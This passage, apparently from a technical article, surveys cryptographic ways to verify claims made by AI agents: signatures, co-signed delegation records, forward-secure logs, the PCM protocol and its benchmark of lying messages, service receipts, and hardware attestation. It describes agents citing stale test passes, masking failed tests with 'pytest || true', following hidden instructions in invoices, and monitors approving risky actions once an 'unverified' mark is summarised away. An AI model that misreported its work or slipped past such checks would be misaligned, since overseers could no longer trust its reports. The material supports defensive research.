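Each receiver shares one key with the planner and can check only the tag made with that key. A compromised planner can therefore compute a correct tag for the payment component and fill bookkeeping's tag with random bytes. The payment component accepts the order and forwards it to bookkeeping, which rejects it. Like lieutenant 1, bookkeeping can't tell which of the other two is at fault, because either the planner attached a bad tag or the payment component made up the order. A signature prevents this disagreement because every receiver runs the same check with the same public key and gets the same result.

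This gap has caused practical problems in PBFT, a protocol that keeps several copies of a service in agreement even if some are compromised. For speed, PBFT uses vectors of tags on requests. *Preserving Performance of Byzantine Fault Tolerant Replica Groups* (Pallemulle, Thorvaldsson and Goldman, 2006) describes how clients could send corrupted tags and force the copies to reorganise repeatedly. The copies stayed consistent but got little work done.

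In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues measured how much a single faulty client could slow a replicated service. PBFT handled up to 61,710 requests per second without faults, and none when the client sent carefully crafted requests. A later protocol, Zyzzyva, fell from 65,999 to none. Their own protocol, Aardvark, requires clients to sign their requests so that all honest copies of the service reach the same verdict on each one. It handled 38,667 per second with or without the faulty client. Aardvark also separates network traffic and regularly replaces the copy that leads the others, so signatures don't account for the whole difference between the protocols.

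Tags can work like signatures if enough other machines help. In *Matrix Signatures*, by Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, the signer sends a message to *n* witness servers, of which at most *f* are compromised. Each server returns a row of *n* tags, one for each server to check later. A server approves the message if its column contains at least *f* + 1 correct tags, since at least one of them must then come from an honest witness. To verify the message, a component asks the servers and needs 2*f* + 1 approvals. The scheme requires *n* to be at least 3*f* + 1, and Aiyer and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can work with fewer servers. Even for *f* = 1, this means four servers and a grid of 16 tags, so ordinary signatures are much simpler for a company that can use them.

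### Signed lies about facts

Comparing orders exposes a planner that sends conflicting ones, but not a compromised component that tells everyone the same lie. Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?*, work out mathematically how much an honest component can still learn. In their model, every component makes *T* noisy observations of a yes-or-no fact, such as whether goods arrived, and the components exchange signed messages. Up to *f* components may lie, and one honest component then has to decide whether the fact is true.

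If every component can talk directly to every other, *f* compromised components can make as many as 2*f* sources useless to the honest component. Suppose the payment component hears from several sources, including A and B. If the goods arrived, A might be compromised and invent observations of an empty warehouse, while B honestly reports a full one. If they didn't arrive, A might be honest while B invents observations of a full warehouse. The payment component receives the same two reports either way, so it can't tell from them whether the goods arrived and has to rely on its other sources. Valid signatures don't help, because both sources really did sign their reports.

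Let *n* be the number of components, including the one that decides, and suppose that all their observations are equally informative. The worst-case probability of a wrong decision then shrinks roughly as

```
e^(-c(n - 2f)T)
```

where *c* measures how informative one component's observations are. With five components and one possible liar, the exponent is 3*cT*, compared with 5*cT* if everyone were certainly honest. The payment component therefore needs about two-thirds more observations for the same reliability. Its own observations always count, because it knows that it isn't lying to itself. If it can't see the warehouse at all and has only two sources, one of which may be compromised, no amount of data will help.

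In a network with missing connections, it also matters where the most informative sources are. Mallick and Chebolu give an example with six components, one possible liar and a single route to three of the components. If the liar is on that route, it can cut off all three. Moving the most informative sources behind the liar lowers the exponent from 9 to 2, although the network and the total quality of the sources stay the same.

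The theorem assumes that the components' observations are independent once the true answer is fixed. AI components often break this assumption. Five agents that run the same model, or read the same delivery note, may all make the same mistake even if none of them is compromised.

### False parents after a key theft

A thief can also use a stolen key to falsely link an output to someone else. Suppose the company's planner sends invoices to an outside firm's agent, and a thief steals the firm's signing key. The thief signs a harmful output and lists a real message from the planner as its parent. An investigator might then conclude that the company requested the work.

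Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compare three ways to record who delegated work to whom. In all of them, ordinary code run by each firm signs a record with the digest of every output it releases, and the language model never handles the key. The designs differ in how they tie a record to its parent:

- In the signed list, the child's record contains the parent record's digest, and the child's firm signs it.
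- In the Merkle variant, the child's record contains the root of a tree over all its ancestors, and again only the child's firm signs it.
- In the co-signed graph, both firms sign a statement that contains the parent record's digest and all the details of the child's record.

The first two designs detect removed, moved or altered records as long as every key is secret. But a thief with the child's key can choose any parent record it can read, compute the digest or the root, and sign. The hashes and the signature are correct, even though the parent's firm never had to agree. The co-signed graph also requires the parent's signature, so it rejects the forged record.

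Liu and Yu express this as a game in which the adversary gets one firm's key and may see co-signed statements for genuine delegations. The adversary wins if a verifier accepts a delegation that the parent's firm never signed. An adversary who holds the child's key always wins against the signed list or the Merkle variant. Winning against the co-signed graph would require forging the parent's signature or finding a hash collision, so the adversary's probability of success is negligible.

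| Stolen key or keys | What the thief attempts | Signed list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Claim an unrelated firm's record as parent | Accepted | Rejected |
| Parent's | Rewrite a record that the child has already cited | Rejected | Rejected |
| One firm's | Rewrite a run of that firm's own records | Accepted | Accepted |
| Parent's and child's | Invent a delegation between the two | Accepted | Accepted |

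In the second row, the child's signed record holds the digest of the parent's original version, so a new version doesn't match it. As the third row shows, a second signature helps only where a delegation crosses from one firm to another. Within one firm, the design requires only that firm's signature.

Co-signing is slower, though not by much compared with running a model. With five records in the ancestry, checking the links took 24.3 microseconds for the signed list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph, not counting the main signature on each record. In a live test, one agent found another through A2A, and the second called a tool over MCP and wrote an answer with a local Llama model. The average task took 770.8 milliseconds without evidence and 813.1 with the co-signed graph. The signed list took longer, 826.2 milliseconds, although it does less work, so some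 of these differences must be noise. Measured more directly, the co-signed graph took 11.6 milliseconds to create the child's evidence and 16.7 to verify it.

The larger drawback is that each delegation fails unless the parent's firm is online and agrees to sign it. The tests used separate processes and servers that the researchers ran themselves, so the results don't show how often this would delay work between real firms. The parent's signature also shows only that its firm approved the delegation. If an attacker is steering the parent's agent and the firm's code signs whatever the agent requests, the attacker gets a genuine co-signature too.

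### Limiting a key to its role

The damage from a stolen key depends on what receivers accept when it is signed with that key. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system for AI agents whose actions pass through several components before they take effect. In one example, a gateway approves a payment to `merchant:9`, a short name for a supplier. An adapter then looks up the supplier's bank account, writes it into the order and signs the result. A compromised adapter could write in the attacker's account instead, and the order would still have a valid signature and be a permitted type of payment.

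The system therefore makes three separate checks:

```
SigValid(key, object)                    did this key sign the object?
RoleAllowed(key, role)                   may this key act at this stage?
TransitionOK(input, output, contract)    is the change between them allowed?
```

The third check compares what the adapter received with what it sent, and most fields must match. The adapter may replace the short name with an account only if a trusted directory has signed a statement linking the two. The adapter doesn't hold the directory's key, so it can't sign such a statement itself.

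A thief who has the invoice reader's key and tries to act as the adapter fails the second check. A thief with the adapter's key passes the first two checks but fails the third if they write in an account that the directory doesn't link to `merchant:9`. But a thief with the key that grants permission for whole tasks can authorise almost anything, and one with the directory's key can link `merchant:9` to their own account. Zheng and Yang acknowledge both risks, and add that the limit on an adapter is only as strict as the rule for what it may change.

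The researchers tested the system with 32 types of fault in four settings, such as payments and email, for a total of 2,560 simulated attacks. None caused a harmful action. The best partial defence they built for comparison let through 65.6%. It checked the order at the gateway and fixed its final form, but not the change in between. They then removed one check at a time from the full system and counted how many of the 128 combinations of fault and setting succeeded. Four succeeded without the check on roles, eight without the check on signed statements such as the directory's, and 16 without authentication of the original permission.

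These counts mostly reflect how many of the designed faults each check addresses. The tests used no language model, and the researchers wrote both the faults and the defence, so we can't use the results to predict how often a real attack would succeed. The three-way split is still useful in much simpler systems. For example, a payment component that looks up the planner's public key should also look up what the planner is allowed to sign.

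### Protecting yesterday's records

A thief can backdate orders even if the stolen key is limited to one role. If the planner signed with one key all year, someone who steals it in December can sign an order dated March, because the signature covers whatever date the key holder writes.

Forward security prevents this by changing the key regularly in a way that nobody can reverse. For a log with keyed tags, the planner's code could do this every night:

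```
tag key for day t:     HMAC(K_t, "tag")
next day's key:        K_(t+1) = HMAC(K_t, "next")
then erase K_t and the tag key
```

Anyone who has Thursday's key can compute Friday's, but computing Wednesday's would mean reversing HMAC. A thief who breaks in on Thursday afternoon can therefore forge entries for all of Thursday and later days, but can't forge a new entry for Wednesday or change an existing one. Changing the key more often exposes fewer past entries, and a busy system could change it after every entry.

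An auditor who holds the first key, K_0, can compute all the others and check the whole log. But the auditor, or anyone who steals K_0, could also forge the whole log, so the auditor's copy needs better protection than the planner's.

Signatures avoid this problem. In a simple version, the company generates 365 key pairs in advance, one for each day of the year, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the public keys. Each signature comes with that day's public key and an inclusion proof of about nine digests, which also establishes the key's date. The planner's code deletes each private key at the end of its day, so a thief gets the keys for the day of the theft and the rest of the year, but none of the earlier ones. In more compact schemes, a single public key stays valid while the private key changes.

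Both methods depend on the code erasing old keys. Companies often keep backups or snapshots of their servers, and a snapshot from Monday contains Monday's key. A thief who finds it can forge everything from Monday onwards, even if the running server has since erased that key.

Forward security also doesn't stop a thief from deleting records. To make deletions detectable, the planner's code could end each day with a tagged entry that records the day's entry count. A thief on Thursday could delete some of Wednesday's entries, or the closing entry, but couldn't forge a closing entry with a lower count. The auditor has to require a closing entry for every completed day, or the thief could delete a whole day unnoticed.

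### Revocation

Once the company discovers a theft, it has to stop receivers from accepting the stolen key. How much work this takes depends on how the ten components share keys. If the planner had its own key pair, the company makes a new one and updates the public key at the other nine components. If it had pairwise keys, the company replaces nine secrets, each at both ends. If all ten components shared one key, all ten need the new one, and any component the company forgets will keep accepting the thief's messages.

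The replacement key has to come from fresh random bits. If the planner's code used the next key in its nightly sequence, the thief could compute that key too. The sequence is one-way, so it protects records written before the theft, but protecting later records requires fresh randomness and a server the thief can no longer access.

Receivers also need to check for revocation again immediately before an action takes effect. A component might approve an order at noon and pay for it at three, and the company might revoke the planner's key in between. Zheng and Yang include this second check, and when they removed it, the attack that relied on a revoked permission succeeded in all four settings. In Liu and Yu's tests, the verifier rejected a child's revoked key. But it checked its local list, and the design has no way to spread a revocation to verifiers at other firms, which would go on accepting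 the key until someone told them.

After revoking a key, the company must still decide what to do with older orders. Without forward security, an order dated before the theft may be genuine, or the thief may have forged and backdated it. Rejecting every order under the old key would discard genuine records, but accepting every order with an early enough date would let forgeries through. If the keys changed daily and the company knows that the theft happened on Thursday, it can keep the orders up to Wednesday and investigate the rest. Often nobody knows the day of the theft, so the company has to assume the earliest plausible date or look for evidence that a particular order existed before then.

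## Evidence recorded by someone other than the sender

An entry in a log that the planner can't edit would be evidence of this kind, provided the log records when it accepted the entry. Careful key management can't stop the planner's own code from signing a false statement, and outside records help with that problem too. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft internet standard for logs of agent activity, warns that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries.

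The remedy is to have another party record what happened, using a key and a log that the agent can't access. That party could be a program that handles the agent's tool calls, the service that receives them, or the hardware that runs the agent's software.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

In October 2026, Bravish Ghosh published Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol described in *PCM*. The name comes from proof-carrying code, but the evidence consists of signed log records rather than formal proofs. The protocol relies on the attesting signer, an ordinary program that holds all the keys and runs where the agent can't interfere with it, for example on another machine.

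1. Before each tool call, the agent asks the signer. The signer applies the company's policy, which may allow the call, refuse it or require a person's approval, and records the decision in an append-only Merkle log.
2. The tool runs, and the signer records the result. If the agent ran the tool itself, the signer marks the result T1, or self-reported. If a separate program, the executor, ran it and reported back over its own connection, the signer marks it T2.
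3. To send a message, the agent writes the text, attaches log records in support of its claims, and asks the signer to sign everything. The signer signs only under that agent's own identity, and sets the time and nonce itself.
4. The receiver checks the signature, the records and their inclusion proofs against public keys it already has. It doesn't need to contact the sender or the signer.

The signer assigns T1 or T2 according to who delivered the report, so an agent gains nothing by writing "T2" into its own result. The distinction is useful even without an attacker, because language models sometimes report success for tool calls that failed.

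The log stores an HMAC of each tool call's arguments, made with a fresh random key that only the agent receives. The agent can later reveal one call's arguments by sending that key, without revealing those of its other calls. A plain digest would let a reader guess short arguments, as with the million possible payment orders.

The first version supports four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a certain web host, and that it wrote a file with a certain digest. The receiver gives each claim one of three results:

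| Result | When the receiver gives it |
|---|---|
| Proven | A record from someone other than the agent establishes the claim |
| Unproven | There is no evidence, only the agent's own report, or a record that may or may not match |
| Failed | The claim is malformed, its evidence doesn't verify, or none of its records support it |

If any claim fails, the receiver rejects the whole message. If none fails but a claim is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat that claim as resting only on the sender's word. The receiver therefore doesn't mistake an honest agent without evidence for a liar. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, all 60 got this verdict.

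Even a T2 record can support a misleading claim. The command `pytest || true` runs a test suite and reports success whether or not the tests pass, and an honest executor would record that success. So PCM fails any claim about tests unless it names exactly one plain test command from a fixed list.

### Grants that can only narrow

The protocol uses a separate record, called a grant, to define what an agent may ask others to do. The signer creates the first grant in a chain only after a named person has approved its exact terms, and the grant expires within 24 hours. If the terms allow it, the holder can ask the signer for a child grant for another agent. The child grant must not permit more than its parent.

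To check this, the signer compares their conditions one at a time. For every condition in the parent, the child needs a condition on the same field that is at least as strict:

```
parent:   amount <= 200   and   order = 81

child:    amount <= 150   and   order = 81     allowed
child:    amount <= 150                        refused: no limit on the order
child:    amount <= 250   and   order = 81     refused: higher amount
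```

Let Sat(*C*) be the set of requests that satisfy all the conditions in *C*. A request that satisfies the child's conditions also satisfies all of the parent's, so Sat(child) is a subset of Sat(parent). The same holds at each later step, so no chain of grants can permit a request outside the terms the person approved.

The rule sometimes refuses a harmless child. For example, "at least 81 and at most 81" means the same as "equal to 81", but the signer rejects it because it doesn't combine conditions. Ghosh accepts this because a fixed table of comparisons is easy to implement identically everywhere. The receiver repeats the whole comparison, which gives some protection against a faulty signer. In a test, the receiver rejected all 11 improper grants that were validly signed with the signer's key.

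### A refund from approval to verdict

The main example in *PCM* is a request from agent A to agent B for a refund of 120 dollars on order 81.

1. A asks the signer for a grant to request refunds of up to 200 dollars on order 81 for one hour, with no right to pass it on. The policy requires a person's approval, so the signer records its decision as entry 3 in the log and its question to Alice as entry 4.
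2. Alice approves. The signer records the answer as entry 5 and issues the grant.
3. A writes the refund request and attaches the grant. It also claims that Alice approved the request, and supports this with entries 3, 4 and 5. The log has nine entries by now, so each comes with a four-digest inclusion proof.
4. The signer signs the message. B verifies it, finds the claim proven and the amount within the grant, and accepts.

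B needs all three entries because agents choose the names of their own calls. A could read a harmless file, name that call "refund-81-approved" and get Alice to approve it. Under an early draft of the protocol, B checked only the approval and would have counted the claim as proven. B now follows the links from the approval to the question to the original decision. It also checks that this approval led to this grant.

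Small changes to the message lead to different verdicts:

| What A does | B's verdict |
|---|---|
| Sends the message as described | Accept |
| Adds a claim that the refund tests passed, without evidence | Accept-unproven |
| Changes one digit of a record's hash | Reject |
| Asks for 500 dollars | Reject, because the grant stops at 200 |

None of this makes A trustworthy. If A is following instructions hidden in an email, it can still request 200 dollars for a customer who is owed nothing. The grant also limits each request but not the total, so B has to keep its own record of which orders it has refunded.

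### The benchmark of 926 messages

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies from 16 classes, including invented events, evidence from another agent's work, expired grants and misleading web addresses. The labels came from what had happened, not from a verifier's verdict.

PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, or 1.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). The comparison covered plain A2A and models of six deployed protocols:

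| What the receiver uses | What that checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing in the message | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | The sender's description of itself | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with a replay check | The sender's signature on a web request, its age and its nonce | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | Whether the records are in a trusted log | 550 |
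| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Signed permission for a purchase | 509 |
| AP2 | Signed permission for a purchase | 504 |
| PCM | Whether outside records support the claim | 10 |

A receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 still accepted 365 lies. SCITT, for example, can confirm that a record is in a log, but it has no rule for checking whether the record supports the sender's claim.

The gap between 10 and 504 is weaker evidence about the protocols' overall quality than it seems. Ghosh designed PCM, the benchmark and the classes of lies. The benchmark tested the other protocols only as models that Ghosh wrote from their specifications, and in each model a lying sender could sign with its own key. Many of the lies also concerned things that some of these protocols were not designed to check. AP2 handles permission to buy things, so its model accepted all 450 lies about tests, web hosts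 and files. But the model rejected 63 lies about approvals only because the test data lacked some values, which makes AP2's score too favourable in that respect. Ghosh estimates that a more faithful AP2 model would accept 553 lies.

PCM's result also comes from a second round of testing. In the first, it accepted 23 of 687 lies. Seven of these used a web address that programs read in different ways, and six used a real approval for a smaller or different request. Ghosh changed the rules to stop both kinds of lie, added 47 messages and ran the benchmark again. This is a good way to improve a protocol, but lies written by someone else would better test the improved version.

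Even then, PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh set in advance, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims with outside evidence. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims. For the remaining two, the agent had reached the website but received a "not found" error, which the executor recorded as a failed call.

The overhead is small by the standards of language models. A message with one claim takes about 4 to 6 kilobytes, and checking a message takes about a millisecond. The sender may have to wait about a second for the signed state of the log to cover its latest records.

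### Old passes and missing records

All 10 accepted lies relied on stale evidence. In five of them, a test suite passed, the code changed, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. The records were genuine, and the claims counted as proven because PCM checks only whether an event happened. A payment order has the same weakness if it cites Monday's delivery record after the company returned the goods on Tuesday.

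A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing evidence older than a set limit. It should measure age from the oldest record, because a sender can always add newer ones. If the receiver knows when the code last changed, it can also refuse any test result from before then. For a file, it can hash its own copy and compare digests to determine whether the evidence applies to that copy.

Showing that something didn't happen is harder. The planner can prove that it made one approved payment, but not that it made no others, since it chooses which records to attach. Ghosh has designed a partial solution for a later version. The signer would add the hash of the agent's latest record to each message, and the sender would have to supply every record from the claimed event up to that one. These records form a hash chain, so the sender couldn't leave out a later test failure. Each record would add about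 a kilobyte. The design wouldn't cover tests that ran in another agent's session, or a different program that overwrote the file.

### Receipts from the service that received the call

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the job of recording to the service that the agent calls. In the running example, the bank would sign a receipt for every payment order it received. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

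1. The company gives its agent an access token, a signed permit for using the service. The token contains the company's public encryption key, which the agent can't replace without invalidating the token's signature.
2. The service carries out or refuses the call. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log.
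4. The company searches the log for a hash of the token, checks each receipt's signature and inclusion proof, and decrypts it.

The company can now compare the planner's report of a payment with the bank's receipt, but it needs its own copy of the order because the receipt holds only a hash. The bank can attest to what it received and how it answered, but it doesn't know whether the finance manager approved the payment. The company normally reads these receipts after the bank has acted, whereas a PCM receiver checks the evidence before it acts.

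The trusted parts are the service, with its signing key, and the registry that lists each service's key. A thief who steals the bank's key can forge receipts from the bank but not from other services. Figuera's rule for revoked keys uses the time at which the log accepted a receipt, so the thief can't evade revocation by backdating a receipt. Forgeries that the log accepted before the revocation still pass. The bank could also help the planner's operator by signing a false receipt. Receipts from other services in the same transaction might expose the lie, but Figuera doesn't guarantee this.

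Missing receipts are a problem here too. An agent that acts without calling any participating service leaves the same empty log as an agent that did nothing. A dishonest log operator could also return only 10 of 20 matching receipts, and those 10 would all be valid. The company can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several logs. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking one took about 0.28, so computing time isn't the reason.

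### Hardware attestation of the running program

A record of an action doesn't show which software performed it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that if an operator secretly switched to a different model, the surrounding software could keep producing correctly signed records. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware platform hash a program as it loads and sign the result.

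Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply this to guardrails, programs that screen what an agent does or writes. The developer of an online agent may advertise a guardrail and never run it. In their system:

1. The developer loads a program containing a public guardrail into a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The platform computes a hash *m* of the program.
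2. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, as data. The program passes it the user's request *x* and applies the guardrail before releasing the response *r*.
3. The platform signs a statement containing *m* and the digest *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*).
4. The user computes *m* from the public code and *d* from the conversation, compares both with the statement, and checks the platform's signature.

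The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification failed every time. Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary server that could run the agent.

Jin and colleagues stress that proving a guardrail ran does not prove the response is safe. In their tests, one guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe content. A malicious developer can also study the public code, look for harmful responses the guardrail misses, and deliver them with a valid proof.

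Sokolov ties a signed record of an agent's action to a hardware statement by including a digest of the action's outcome and a fresh random number from the verifier. In a small test, the verifier accepted a genuine statement and detected a changed model measurement, a replayed statement and a forged outcome. The test used a simulated security chip and a made-up digest in place of a real model's, so it supports the protocol's design but not the security of any hardware. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do, which is closer to what a receiver wants to know.

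Users of hardware attestation have to trust the chip maker or cloud provider, as well as the measured program. An attacker who obtains an attestation key can sign a false statement about any program. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP protection derives its attestation keys. AMD derives these keys so that old firmware can't compute the keys of newer firmware, but an attacker with the root secret can. A false statement could therefore also claim that the machine was up to date.

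Another attack, TEE.fail, needs physical access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech put a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted keys from Intel and AMD environments. The need for physical access is reassuring if a cloud provider the user trusts holds the machine, but much less so if the machine belongs to the operator whose honesty is in doubt.

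### Is trust only moved elsewhere?

One could object that these methods just replace trust in the agent with trust in something else. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation moves the trust question rather than dissolving it, and the same is true of signers and receipts. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on what the company has to trust afterwards:

| Who records | Trusted part | What a compromise allows |
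|---|---|---|
| PCM's attesting signer | The signer and its key, the executors, other programs that report events, and the people who approve | With the key, forged messages, grants and log records for every agent under that signer |
| The service that received the call | The service and its key, and the registry of keys | With the service's key, forged receipts from that service |
| The hardware platform | The chip maker or cloud provider, and the measured program | With an attestation key, false statements about which program ran |

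Moving trust from the planner to the signer is an improvement. Hidden text in an invoice can steer the planner, but the signer handles the same text only as data. The signer performs a few fixed operations, such as recording calls and signing messages, and engineers can test each one. PCM includes 187 test cases, each with a fixed expected result. An attacker who has taken over the planner now needs a software flaw in the signer, a stolen key or a person who can be deceived. Companies know how to reduce these familiar risks, but nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore hostile text.

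However, the signer also concentrates risk. In the first version of PCM, one key signs messages, grants and the state of the log, so anyone who obtains it can forge all three. Independent witnesses can co-sign the state of the log, which makes a rewritten history detectable, but they don't sign messages or grants. Executors must also record the correct tool name. If one recorded an ordinary web request under the name of a command-line tool, the receiver could conclude that a test suite had passed when it never ran.

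If the company controls the signer, the evidence is independent of the planner but not of the company. That may be enough for the payment component, which belongs to the same company. An outside bank would still have to trust the company, so it would learn more from receipts signed by other firms. If the recorder receives false information, such as a report of a delivery that never arrived, the log will contain that false information no matter who signs it.

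### How a claim loses its "unproven" status

A receiver can check a claim's status correctly and then fail to record that status. Suppose the planner receives an unproven claim that the goods arrived and saves only "goods arrived" in its memory. When it writes a payment order the next day, nothing in the saved note shows that the claim was unproven.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this verification-status laundering and measures its effects. The experiment used 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard, and 11 language models as monitors that approve or refuse them. One version of the accompanying note read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". The other contained only the last four words. Approval rates for five of the monitors were:

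| Monitor | Marked as unverified | Without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

The shorter note also leaves out who made the claim, so the figures combine two effects. Mistral-7B ignored the mark altogether.

The mark often disappears even when no attacker removes it. When Hu had five models compress notes for storage in memory, the models dropped the unverified status in 36% to 90% of cases. Hu then passed marked notes through a summarising model and a memory model before a monitor saw them. Approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor. However, the mark had not made the monitors very discerning, since they had also refused 47% to 100% of safe requests with it in place. After the summaries, they refused no safe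 requests.

Better summaries helped only a little. Even when the summarising model kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases, two monitors approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. Some of these summaries left the caveat until the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim of authorisation. Telling the monitors to accept only verified authorisation fixed the problem for two models, worsened it for a third, and caused a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Most of the models were small, so larger ones may do better, but companies would have to test that on their own systems.

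Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build such a system. In the running example, ordinary code would copy the status from message to message, and the payment component would refuse any order that depends on an unproven claim. If the planner combines several claims in a new sentence, the safe choice is to treat that sentence as unproven until someone supplies evidence for it.

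PCM requires the evidence for a claim to come from the sender's own session, so agent B can't tell agent C that agent A's tests passed and cite A's records as evidence. B can forward A's original message, and C can check it for an audit, but PCM forbids C to act on it because it is addressed to B.
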